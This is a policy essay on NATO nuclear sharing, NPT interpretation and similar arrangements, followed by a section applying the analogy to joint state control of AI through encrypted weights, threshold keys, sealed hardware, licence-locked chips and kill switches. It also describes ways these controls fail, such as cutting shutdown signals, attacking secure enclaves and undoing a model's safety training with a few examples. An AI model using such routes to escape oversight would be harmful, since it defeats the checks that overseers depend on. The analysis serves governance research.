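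A more convincing American promise can make an ally more nervous. Research by Lauren Sukin, which Majnemer cites, found that South Koreans who believed more strongly in American nuclear commitments could be more inclined to want their own nuclear weapons, because they feared that the United States would use its arsenal against their wishes. That finding may not apply to Europe, where the more recent worry is that the United States would not defend its allies. Polling in several NATO countries in 2025 found a steep fall in trust that it would.

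### Keeping the decision national

An ally worried that Washington would not act could seek to increase the number of governments able to say yes. In 2026 the American scholars Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press proposed that France and Britain should be able to release some of their air-delivered nuclear weapons to other allies in a crisis. Under this "three-key system", any one of the American, French and British leaders could give the go-ahead, so none of them would have a veto. On the illustrative figures, the chance of a justified strike going ahead would be 0.999, but the chance of an unjustified one would rise to 0.271. Rühle doubts that France would launch nuclear weapons in a NATO operation against the wishes of the other two. Britain would also have to acquire air-delivered weapons before it could release any, since it keeps its own warheads on submarines.

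France offers allies a part in its nuclear operations without a vote on them. President Emmanuel Macron announced this policy, called forward deterrence or *dissuasion avancée*, at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026. He said there would be "no sharing in the ultimate decision", in the translation by Breaking Defense (2026), or in its planning or implementation. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), he also refused to share the definition of France's vital interests, which it would use nuclear weapons to defend. He offered no strict guarantee, arguing that one would lower the threshold for nuclear war and make things too predictable for an enemy.

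France has accepted since its 1972 defence white paper that events beyond its borders can affect its vital interests (Fayet, 2026, *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*). In 2026 it expanded the role of its allies, who may now join French nuclear exercises, support French nuclear operations with conventional forces and temporarily host French strategic aircraft. Macron named Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark as partners. France would set up a political body with each of them to work on threats, communications and managing escalation. He also asked Europeans to build up early warning, air defence and long-range conventional strike, which would help protect France as well.

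France might send the aircraft abroad without their warheads. Macron spoke only of "elements" of the strategic forces, and Ifri, a research institute in Paris, notes that the French text limits such deployments to particular circumstances, which Ifri interprets as a crisis. *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports that France does not plan to station nuclear weapons in the partner countries. A host would therefore have no French bombs in its vaults in peacetime and no part in dropping them, though it could presumably refuse to let French aircraft land.

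France's nuclear cooperation with other European countries has moved quickly in practice. By July a nuclear-capable French Rafale had stayed temporarily at Nörvenich, near Cologne, according to Höller (2026), in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*. In October French and British forces held their first joint airborne nuclear exercise. An analyst quoted by Ruitenberg (2026), in *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*, called it a revolution for a French force that had always operated alone. In November France held a nuclear-deterrence exercise with Sweden that involved no actual nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*). By then France was working with ten other European countries, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Meduza's *France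 and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026).

Because France decides alone, the policy avoids the drawbacks of a second veto. It also adds to the number of governments that might respond to an attack on Europe. If Paris and Washington each controlled their own weapons and judged independently, the probability that at least one would approve a strike would be 0.99 if the strike were justified and 0.19 if it were not. A second possible protector helps an ally that fears abandonment, provided that France would really act for it. It doesn't help an ally that fears entrapment, and hosting French aircraft may increase that ally's danger.

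Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) says the aim is to give partners a greater stake while France keeps command and control. Rühle replies that this leaves the old problem in place, because a French president would face the same choice over Berlin as an American one. Macron had little room to offer more. Ifri describes strong pressure from the far right and the far left against any hint of sharing the decision. As Macron said in his speech, the French constitution gives the decision to the president alone, who answers to the French people. The allies now preparing their air bases for French jets have no say in that decision, or in the 2027 election that will choose the next president.

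## The non-proliferation bargain and attempts to copy the arrangement

None of the four European allies that would deliver American nuclear bombs has built its own. Supporters of nuclear sharing regard this as its greatest benefit. They argue that the hosts gave up having their own arsenals in return for American protection and a part in the nuclear mission. No single document records that exchange, but the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) comes closest. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty largely between themselves and opened it for signature on 1 July 1968.

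### What the treaty forbids

The NPT recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I bars them from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. It also bars them from helping a non-nuclear state to make, acquire or gain control of such weapons. Article II bars all other members from receiving nuclear weapons or control over them, making or otherwise acquiring them, and seeking or accepting help in making them.

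Neither article mentions alliances, foreign bases, training or war. Whether the arrangement at Kleine Brogel is legal therefore depends on what "transfer" and "control" mean.

The United States set out its reading of the treaty in four short answers to questions from its allies, and gave the answers to the Soviet Union on 28 April 1967. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017), a history by a NATO arms control official, reprints them in full in an annex. According to the answers, the treaty set out only what was prohibited. It covered bombs and warheads, so an ally could still receive aircraft and missiles. Allies could plan and consult as long as no weapon, or control over one, was transferred. American weapons on allied soil involved no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", and at that point the treaty "would no longer be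 controlling".

American custody, which American law already required, therefore mattered under the treaty too. As long as the squadron at the base could refuse to hand over a bomb, the United States had transferred nothing. On this reading, the treaty would have stopped applying by the time the squadron handed one over.

### How Moscow came to accept the American reading

The Soviet government worried mainly about West Germany. In October 1963 Khrushchev told his allies that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear arrangements if a treaty kept the weapons out of West German hands. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected strongly, and the Soviet position hardened after Khrushchev fell from power a year later. A Soviet draft of September 1965 would have denied non-nuclear states any right to participate in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Spurgeon Keeny, on the staff of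 the US National Security Council, thought this would outlaw what NATO was already doing. But he guessed Moscow might drop the wording if Washington gave up the Multilateral Force, a proposed jointly owned fleet.

Keeny was right. In September 1966 Rusk met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in New York. Gromyko accepted that the treaty should list only prohibitions and should cover warheads but not the means of delivering them. The two sides also agreed that the treaty would not govern control of nuclear weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off".

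Over the next week, a joint working group settled the wording. According to Alberque, the Soviets dropped their proposed bans on "participation" in nuclear arrangements, on "access" to the weapons, on placing them in allied territory, and on giving allies information about their use. The last of these would have prohibited training. The Americans accepted a ban on transfers through a group of states, which ruled out the fleet. Washington had already lost most of its interest in the fleet, so it gave up little by agreeing.

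Moscow never formally endorsed the American reading. It received the four answers in April 1967 without comment and did not raise NATO's arrangements again in the negotiations. Rusk had hoped for this silence, because an open Soviet contradiction would have given West German and Italian opponents of the treaty an excuse to reject it. In an April 1968 letter, Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach admitted that Moscow "could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations". *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) quotes the letter and leaves open whether the Soviet silence amounted to legal consent.

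The historical record leaves little doubt that Moscow acquiesced. It knew the American position, had strong reasons to object, and made no accusation in the treaty's review process until 2014.

### Whether sharing breaks the treaty

Hood, an international lawyer at the University of Auckland, had always read the treaty as prohibiting nuclear sharing. When she applied the standard rules of treaty interpretation, she found that the text settled only one of the four disputed practices.

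| Practice | American reading | Objection | Hood's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationing bombs in a host state | No transfer while Americans keep custody | Moving a weapon to another country is a transfer | Ambiguous |
| Training allied crews | The treaty does not address it | It helps a non-nuclear state to gain control | Ambiguous |
| Planning nuclear use together | No control changes hands | Influence over use is a form of control | Ambiguous |
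| Handing over a bomb in wartime | The treaty no longer applies | The treaty has no exception for war | Not permitted |

The best argument against training allied crews is that Article I forbids helping a non-nuclear state gain control of a nuclear weapon. Belgian crews train to take control of one, whoever guards it until then. An ally with the aircraft, the crews and the bombs at its base needs only one more decision to become a nuclear power in practice. At the treaty's 1985 review conference, Peru doubted that the nuclear powers were complying and pointed out that some had declared their intention to transfer control in a conflict.

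But the ally cannot make that decision. In *China's Underwhelming Effort to Undermine NATO's Nuclear Deterrent*, Alberque (2025) replies that a pilot who learns to carry and drop a bomb acquires neither a weapon nor the knowledge to build one. The negotiating record also supports him, since the Soviets proposed wording against training and then withdrew it.

The American argument that the treaty lapses in wartime is weaker. A member may leave the treaty if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice. Members would have little need for that rule if the treaty lapsed whenever war began. In 1985 they also agreed that strict observance of Articles I and II was central to preventing proliferation "under any circumstances", which Hood takes to include war.

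In reply, Alberque argues that the treaty exists to prevent nuclear war and would already have failed if its members fought one. He cites Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote the standard history of the negotiations and thought such a war would breach the treaty badly enough to void it. The argument is persuasive for an all-out war between Washington and Moscow, but much less so for a single bomb dropped to stop a conventional advance. Rusk and Gromyko had agreed about general war, but the American answer of 1967 referred to any decision to go to war.

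It is also unclear how many governments knew the American reading when they signed. A 2024 report by two Chinese nuclear and arms control bodies claimed that few did. Alberque replies that newspapers had covered nuclear sharing for years and that Washington gave its answers to the other members of the negotiating committee in Geneva. Hood finds no evidence that all the members outside NATO received them. The United States published the answers on 9 July 1968, after 56 states had signed, and a Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing the American position. Alberque points out that the diplomat had not attended the talks and that none of the 56 threatened to withdraw its signature. He shows convincingly that sharing was publicly known, but a government could have known about the bombs in Europe without knowing that Washington expected the treaty to lapse in a war.

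Hood suggests that opponents rely instead on Article VI, which obliges members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. She argues that if NATO's members had been making progress on disarmament, the alliance should have begun giving up sharing long ago. But that argument applies to nuclear arsenals in general and is no special reason to object to an allied pilot delivering an American weapon.

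### Whether sharing kept allies from building weapons

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that a successor might face 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s. Far fewer countries built the bomb, and *Articulating the logic of nuclear-sharing* (Mattelaer, 2019) says NATO's arrangements "demonstrably" helped counter proliferation in Europe. West Germany is the most important test of this claim, because it had the industry to build a bomb and an obvious reason to want one.

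West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but by December 1957, the month when NATO approved its stockpile plan, it had begun a secret project with France and Italy to develop them. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) traces West Germany's interest to newspaper reports that the United States was about to cut its forces. Neither nuclear sharing nor American pressure had stopped the project when Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France and cancelled it in June 1958.

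For the next decade Bonn kept its position ambiguous. It resisted early drafts of the NPT and built up a civilian nuclear industry that could eventually enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, both possible routes to a bomb. Lanoszka doubts that Bonn intended to build one, but it left Washington and Moscow unsure. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy credits West Germany's nuclear restraint to American threats to abandon it, combined with assurances of protection if it complied. In a largely favourable review, *Article Review 50*, Miller (2016) highlights Gerzhoy's finding that 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Miller adds that West Germany was interested in having its own even though its troops had physical access to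 American weapons under the stockpile plan. This was the loosest form of sharing the United States ever allowed.

Lanoszka is sceptical about the threats too. Washington repeatedly linked its troop levels to West German purchases of American arms, which were meant to offset the cost of the troops, but Bonn often failed to pay what it had promised. In the first year of the 1964 agreement, it paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion due. If American pressure could not reliably make Bonn pay, it is hard to believe that pressure alone made it renounce nuclear weapons. Lanoszka thinks domestic politics had more to do with Bonn's final choice.

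The best evidence for sharing comes from September 1966, when Chancellor Ludwig Erhard told President Johnson that nobody expected a jointly owned force any longer, provided the German people knew "which voice they would have in nuclear strategy". The promise of consultation, through what became the Nuclear Planning Group, made it easier for Bonn to give up the jointly owned force, which had been the main obstacle to the treaty. This supports the seat in the planning group more than the assignment of bombs to German aircraft.

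Other countries' choices also suggest that sharing was only part of the explanation. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 1968 without taking part in sharing. Jan Prawitz, a former Swedish official, wrote that it did so partly because it believed American and NATO guarantees covered it anyway. South Korea pursued its own nuclear weapons in the 1970s even though it had American ones on its soil. Lanoszka concludes that allies judged American promises more by the number of troops in their country than by the nuclear weapons there.

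Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, makes the more defensible claim that sharing worked as one of several assurances, alongside large American forces. West Germany received all of them at once, so nobody can isolate the effect of sharing. Sharing probably helped, but it is too strong to say that it demonstrably did.

The bargain is now under strain in Germany. Some members of the Alternative for Germany party have called for German nuclear weapons, according to *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?* (Payne, 2026). Klaus Naumann, a former head of the German armed forces, has co-signed a call for Germany to join a European deterrent. Van Hooft blames much of the allies' doubt on American conduct, including threats to annex Greenland and to leave NATO.

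### The Soviet successor states in 1992

The Soviet Union had its own version of nuclear sharing. It stationed nuclear weapons in East Germany from 1958 and later in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, under arrangements that Alberque describes as similar to NATO's. The Soviet Union did not give its allies comparable consultation, however.

When the Soviet Union broke up, its nuclear weapons were spread across several new states. Russia inherited the chain of command and with it the ability to launch them. The other republics did not ask for that ability, but some wanted a say over the weapons on their territory until Russia removed them. In 1992, Carnovale considered whether NATO's dual-key system could give them that say and concluded that it could not.

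His main practical objection was that Russia would have had to train Ukrainian, Belarusian or Kazakh officers to operate weapons that it was trying to take home. New coded locks would also have been expensive. The political obstacle was greater still. The United States had feared that even its allies might seize its weapons, and the former Soviet republics were not Russia's allies. Their politics were less predictable, and they distrusted Russia and one another.

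Carnovale thought a political veto was more promising. Russia had already agreed to obtain the approval of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan before using strategic weapons, and to consult the other new states. No similar agreement covered shorter-range weapons. The three republics had no physical means of enforcing their veto, so its value depended on trust, and there was little trust. Their position was closer to Italy's at Aviano than to Belgium's at Kleine Brogel.

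He also recommended adding locks if the withdrawals fell far behind schedule, using Western money or technology if necessary. He advised preparing to disable warheads that Russian troops might have to abandon. All these measures were meant to be temporary. Russia finished withdrawing the warheads in November 1996.

### Russia and Belarus

Belarus removed a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons in a referendum on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons there. The next month, Russian instructors began training Belarusian crews for Su-25 aircraft and Iskander short-range missiles. Putin said in June that the first warheads had arrived, and the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, said in December that the transfers were complete.

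Putin justified Russia's arrangement with Belarus by comparing it to NATO's. The Americans had for decades stationed weapons with their allies and trained allied crews, he said, and Russia would do the same "without violating our obligations". Russia had called NATO's arrangements a violation of the NPT as recently as 2022. According to Alberque, it dropped the complaint after making its own arrangement.

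Russia says it keeps custody. Sergei Shoigu, then its defence minister, said in May 2023 that Russia would control the weapons and decide whether to use them. Lukashenko said the following month that he would not hesitate to use them if Belarus were attacked. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and Lukashenko's does not settle whether Belarus could stop a Russian launch from its territory. Belarus could presumably withhold its own aircraft and missile crews, but Russia has many other ways to deliver a warhead.

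Outsiders can confirm much less than the two presidents have announced. In 2023 Kristensen and colleagues described the presence of Russian warheads in Belarus as a Russian claim. The training and the missiles are easier to observe, but they do not prove that warheads are there, since a state can train crews and deploy launchers while keeping the warheads at home.

### South Korea and "dual control"

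South Korea does not take part in nuclear sharing, but according to van Hooft, its leaders have asked the United States to explore an arrangement and asked NATO countries how theirs works. In surveys of South Korean elites, many of those who oppose a national arsenal said they would prefer "dual control" by Seoul and Washington.

An arrangement like Belgium's or a written promise like Italy's would give South Korea no more control than those hosts have. A second code held by South Korea would come closest to the ordinary meaning of dual control, but no European host has one.

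South Korea's history suggests that its main fear has been abandonment, which no veto would ease. In 1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist proposed that the United States prevent proliferation by giving his country the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The American ambassador thought this made no sense, because South Korea was already a US ally and had American nuclear weapons on its territory. But President Jimmy Carter was planning to withdraw the American ground troops. Lanoszka notes that the United States had only recently pressed South Korea into ratifying the NPT, and that South Korean violations of nuclear safeguards continued into the early 1980s.

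In April 2023 the United States and South Korea agreed to consult on nuclear weapons without stationing any in South Korea. They created a Nuclear Consultative Group, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. West Germany accepted a similar arrangement in 1966, but it already had American nuclear weapons on its soil.

The American reading of the NPT would permit a sharing arrangement in South Korea as readily as in Europe. Alberque stresses that Washington has never claimed that NATO is exempt because its arrangements are older than the treaty. Hood's objection to a wartime handover would apply equally in both places.

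### What NATO had and the copies lacked

The NATO countries that hosted American weapons wanted them as protection against an enemy they shared with the United States. This gave both sides a reason to keep working together at the bases even when they distrusted each other. In 1992 Russia wanted its weapons back and the other former Soviet republics wanted them gone, so neither side had much reason to build a permanent system of joint control.

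The allies could also offer restraint in return. West Germany could plausibly have built a bomb, and its decision not to was valuable to Washington and even more valuable to Moscow. Belarus had no Soviet warheads left after 1996 and showed no sign of a nuclear weapons programme before the Russian deployment, so Russia obtained no new restraint, though it may have gained a forward base and a political signal.

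Several NATO countries hosted the weapons and discussed nuclear policy with other allies in the Nuclear Planning Group. A host that disagreed with the United States could look for support there. Belarus has to deal with Russia alone, and South Korea would be in the same position with the United States unless Japan or another ally joined.

South Korea comes closest to the NATO case, since it shares an enemy with the United States, hosts American troops and could build its own bomb. But the Soviet Union, NATO's main adversary, had helped to write the NPT and acquiesced in NATO's arrangement in return for a ban on the jointly owned fleet. China joined the treaty only in 1992 and made no such deal. The 2024 Chinese report already argues that nuclear sharing with South Korea or Japan would violate the treaty.

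## What could be split in an AI system

At Kleine Brogel, the Belgians hold the aircraft and the Americans hold the bombs. To copy this arrangement for an AI system, two governments would have to hold different parts of it, so that neither could run it alone. Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialized chips, which produces a file of billions of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and nobody can run it without both.

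### Matching the parts

Suppose an American company stored an encrypted model in a Belgian data centre and only the US government had the key. Belgium would have the building, the electricity and the chips, but no usable model. The United States would have custody because it could refuse to unlock the file, and it would release the model by sending the key. Belgium could still stop the model from running there by cutting the power, as Turkey did at Incirlik in 2016, though for other reasons.

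| In nuclear sharing | In an AI system | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead | Model weights | A file can be in many places at once, and a company usually owns it |
| Aircraft and air base | Chips and data centres | Chips can also train new models, but aircraft cannot make bombs |
| PAL code | Decryption key | A crew can relock a bomb, but nobody can relock a decrypted copy that someone has taken away |
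| Order to use the weapon | Authority to instruct the model | An order covers one strike, but a model may receive millions of instructions a day |

An encrypted model is safer to leave with a host than a locked bomb, because a stolen bomb is valuable even while locked, whereas an encrypted file is useless to a thief without the key.

Chips are a poor match for aircraft because a host with enough of them could train its own model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that several writers therefore compare chips to enriched uranium. Both comparisons are partly right because the same chips can train a model and run it.

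Another difference is that the US government owns its bombs, while companies own most AI models. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. A government that promised an ally joint control of a leading model would first have to obtain that control from a company.

### Splitting a key

Encryption scrambles the weights with a key, which is a very large number. Two governments could each take half of that number, but each would then know half the key, and losing either half would mean losing the model. A threshold scheme can avoid both problems by turning the key into n shares. Any k shares recover the key, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

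The standard version, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line but one does not. Suppose that any two of three states should be able to recover the secret number 7. Whoever sets up the scheme picks another number at random, say 3, and uses the line 7 + 3x. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2. Each state receives one point on the line:

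- State A, at x = 1, gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- State B, at x = 2, gets 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2.
- State C, at x = 3, gets 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5.

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0, which no state receives. If A and B combine their shares, one step along the line takes the value from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from A's point gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Any other pair of states would get the same answer.

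State A can learn nothing about the secret on its own. It knows that the line has the value 10 at x = 1, but not how steep the line is. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9; and so on, up to a secret of 10 and a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Because the slope was chosen at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely, and a faster computer would not help. The remainders matter because in ordinary arithmetic, if A knew that the slope was positive, it could tell that the secret was less than 10.

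A real key needs a prime number far larger than 11, and a rule that requires three shares uses a curve instead of a line.

The choice of k determines who has a veto. If two states hold shares and both must contribute, each can block the other, as with the two keys to Thor. If any two of three are enough, no state can unlock the model alone or stop the other two from unlocking it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests that, "if technically feasible", decrypting the weights of a model built jointly by several democracies should require the agreement of two-thirds of the founding states. With the nine founders it lists, any four could block decryption, and any six could unlock the model, even without the United States.

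Splitting the key protects it only while the shares are kept apart. Whoever sets up the scheme knows the key, and so does anyone who later combines the shares. A state that combined them on its own computer could keep using the key without the other states' consent.

### Sealed hardware

The states could avoid this by combining the shares inside a machine that none of them can open. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a suitable device, which they call a flexHEG. It is a tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip, its memory and a second processor that checks and encrypts everything going in or out. Joined to a threshold scheme, it could work like this:

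1. A sealed device creates the key, encrypts the weights and gives each state one share of the key.
2. Another sealed device, in the data centre that is to run the model, proves cryptographically that it is genuine and that nobody has opened it.
3. The states that consent send it their shares, encrypted so that only this device can read them.
4. The device combines the shares, decrypts the weights in its own memory and runs the model. Users send questions and receive answers, but the weights never leave the enclosure in readable form.
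5. If anyone tries to break in, the device wipes its secrets. It could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

This gives negative control to any group of states that can withhold enough shares to prevent the key from being rebuilt. They keep that control after the model starts only if the device regularly deletes the key and needs the shares again to continue. Otherwise they consent only once, as the Americans do when they hand over a bomb.

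Sealed hardware could also give an ally positive control, which NATO's coded locks never did. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading state could let another state run its model on sealed devices under the recipient's control. The recipient would have "irrevocable private black box access", meaning it could use the model whenever it liked but could not copy it, modify it or remove its safeguards. The supplier would keep the weights secret but could no longer refuse access. This would be more valuable than a veto to an ally that fears abandonment.

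Parts of this technology exist. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a protected area for confidential computing, which shields data from the machine's owner. Researchers have used such systems to build prototypes of tests in which neither the tester nor the developer sees the other's secrets. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) lists flexHEGs among technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. It rates control of training runs by several parties as "speculative", with no prototype at all.

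Attacks on earlier protected areas give reason for caution. Ansari lists a series of them against Intel's SGX, which was supposed to keep data safe even from a computer's owner. A host state would have the sealed devices in its own buildings for years, where its engineers and intelligence services could try to break into them. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

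### Chips that need a licence

Encrypting a model's weights controls that model only. A licence requirement built into the chips would apply to any model that someone tried to train or run on them. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design:

1. When someone switches the chip on, its usage allowance is zero and it cannot do useful work.
2. The chip generates a random number, which its owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
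3. The authority uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the allowance goes up.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

Petrie would put thousands of separate copies of this lock in each chip, each controlling a small but necessary part of the chip's work. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand copies would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area.

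The lock has to work by withholding permission. Petrie and colleagues point out that the chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block an order to stop. If the owner blocked a licence instead, they would only disable their own chip.

The authority can be a group of states. The signatures that the chip requires would then determine what each state could do:

| Signatures needed | What one state can do alone | If one state cannot be reached |
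|---|---|---|
| All three of three | Stop the chips | The chips stop |
| Any two of three | Neither stop them nor keep them running | The chips keep running |
| Any one of three | Keep the chips running | The chips keep running |

Requiring every signature gives each state negative control and suits a government that fears entrapment. Accepting any one signature gives each state positive control over the chips, because nobody's chips can be disabled unless all the major states agree. For this reason, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the flexHEG report, mentions the one-signature rule as one possible protection against abuse. But the rule offers almost no protection against dangerous use by one of those states, because that state could license itself.

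How long a licence lasts also matters. Petrie's examples range from two licences a day to one a month. Under a monthly licence, a state that objected on the second day might have to wait four weeks for its refusal to take effect. If licences were issued twice a day, the state could stop the chips within hours, but a broken communications link could also stop them that quickly.

Simple commercial licences of this sort already exist, such as Intel On Demand, which Ansari mentions and which lets customers unlock extra features on processors they already have. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version for AI chips, in which each licence would work as a temporary password for a set amount of computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using such licences as a "pause button" that lets governments halt large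 training runs even after the chips have been sold and installed.

No AI chip is known to require licences from several states to run. Ansari judged in April 2026 that built-in off-switches still needed research and development. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop locks of this general kind, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Chips already sold would have no lock.

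Petrie designed the lock mainly to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars to spend. A host state that fell out with its partners would be a harder case, because it would be a government openly trying to unlock chips in its possession. The paper calls that case "ambitious". The lock is therefore more convincing against smugglers than against a party to the agreement.

### Shutdown switches

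Forethought proposes a blunter form of control, with half of the shared project's data centres in the United States and half in other founding states. The data centres would have "kill switches" that the leaders of every founding state could use. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once the project had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposal does not explain how the switches would work.

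A shutdown switch gives its holder only negative control. If any one of nine states could shut down all the data centres, and each left its switch alone in 99% of crises, the data centres would stay on in only 91% of crises. The same arithmetic applies to vetoes in NATO.

A switch operated from abroad also has the weakness that Petrie and colleagues identified in chips. A government seizing a data centre on its own soil could cut the cable that carried the shutdown signal. The foreign partner could instead station staff beside the power supply, but they would be in much the same position as the lone American sentry at a German airfield in 1960. Making the data centre depend on a regular signal to keep running would solve the problem, but that arrangement is effectively a licence.

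A government can already shut down a data centre on its own territory by cutting off the electricity or sending in the police, without any special technology. Spreading the data centres over several countries would give each host a veto over the machines on its territory. But another host could keep running the model if it had the weights and could decrypt them.

### Copies and replacements

When a crew returns an unused B61, the American custodians know that the crew no longer has it, but someone who returns or deletes a file may have kept a copy. Stealing a copy would leave the original unchanged, and encryption offers no protection once a readable copy has left the sealed hardware.

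The safeguards a developer trains into a model would not protect a leaked copy for long. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. They used the company's own service for customizing models, so they did not even need the weights. Gomes argues that one country's restrictions on access are unlikely to contain the spread of models whose weights are already public, because files are so easy to copy.

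The developer is the hardest party to control because it has the weights before anyone encrypts them and can keep a copy. Its partners could rule this out only if training took place inside sealed devices. Petrie and colleagues propose that such devices log every other device that receives the weights, so that the developer could prove that no copy had left the approved group. The logs would not cover a second project in an ordinary data centre.

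A developer that kept no copy of the model would still know how to train another, and would not necessarily have to start from scratch. Ansari lists several ways to transfer abilities from an existing model to a new one, including distillation, which trains the new model on the old one's answers. Those answers have to leave the sealed hardware for the model to be of any use.

Wohlstetter's objection to the Multilateral Force, that a veto over some weapons does not restrain a state that has others, therefore applies even more strongly to AI. An ally that held part of the key to one model could not restrain a developer that had another model of similar ability, and the developer could produce that second model in secret. Licensed chips would address this problem better than encrypted weights because they could block the training of a replacement, but only if the developer had no large supply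 of unlicensed chips.

### Consent to what?

Agreeing to the "use" of an AI model is broader than agreeing to the single act of dropping a bomb, because the same model might be used for translation, medical research, weapons design and cyberattacks on the same day. A government could not approve each request separately, so the partners would have to define what needs consent.

The two governments could try to use hardware to enforce a ban on harmful uses. *International Security Applications* argues that this probably would not work, because harm often depends on what someone does with an answer. A chip cannot detect whether a request to find weaknesses in a computer network comes from the network's owner or an attacker. It would be easier to enforce rules about things the hardware can measure, such as which model is running, on which devices, and with which safeguards switched on.

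Privacy makes this harder, because an ally that wanted dependable access would probably also want to keep its questions secret from the supplier, especially questions about its own defence. But a supplier that cannot see the questions can consent only to a general arrangement. It could build in limits beforehand and trust the sealed hardware to apply them, much as the United States could give a host country a list of permitted targets.

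It would also have to enforce those limits on another government. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use. Fifteen relied on technology already in commercial production, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

Large training runs are better suited to joint consent because they are few, take a long time to prepare, and have a definite start. Ansari's hardware survey describes proposals that would allow such a run to begin only after every party had signed its approval, and compares this to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. The proposals do not settle basic questions, such as who should hold the signing keys and what should happen if one party does not answer.

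Withholding joint consent to daily use would also be disruptive. A bomb normally sits in its vault, so a government that refuses to use it interrupts nothing. But if ministries, hospitals and companies relied on a shared model, a government that let the licence lapse would cause an outage, quite possibly in its own country. It might therefore be reluctant to use its veto even when it had good reason. It might also threaten an outage to get its way in an unrelated dispute over trade or territory. Ansari thinks many states would reject remote shutdown for this reason, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how to divide the power among several governments.

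A partial remedy is to guarantee that some uses continue whatever happens. Petrie and colleagues call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. Small groups of chips could always run, and so could models that the states had approved as safe. This would make a refusal less damaging and so easier to carry out. But the states could not revoke an approval, even if they discovered years later that the model was dangerous.

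### A lock that both sides can inspect

The United States could keep the details of the permissive action link secret, because the host countries did not rely on it to restrain the Americans. A lock on a jointly controlled AI system would have to restrain both governments, so each would want to check that the other had not left itself a way around it.

Cryptography helps with part of this. In Petrie's main design, the chip contains only the public key for checking licences, while the secret key for signing them is kept elsewhere. An inspector could take the chip apart and examine every circuit without learning how to forge a licence. Petrie and colleagues also propose publishing the full design of the sealed hardware and letting every party monitor its manufacture.

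A published design does not prove that the chips in a data centre match it. Inspectors would have to choose chips at random and destroy some of them to look inside. Ansari cites a framework for auditing AI companies. The framework's highest level includes such tests and short-notice inspections, but its designers do not consider that level feasible yet.

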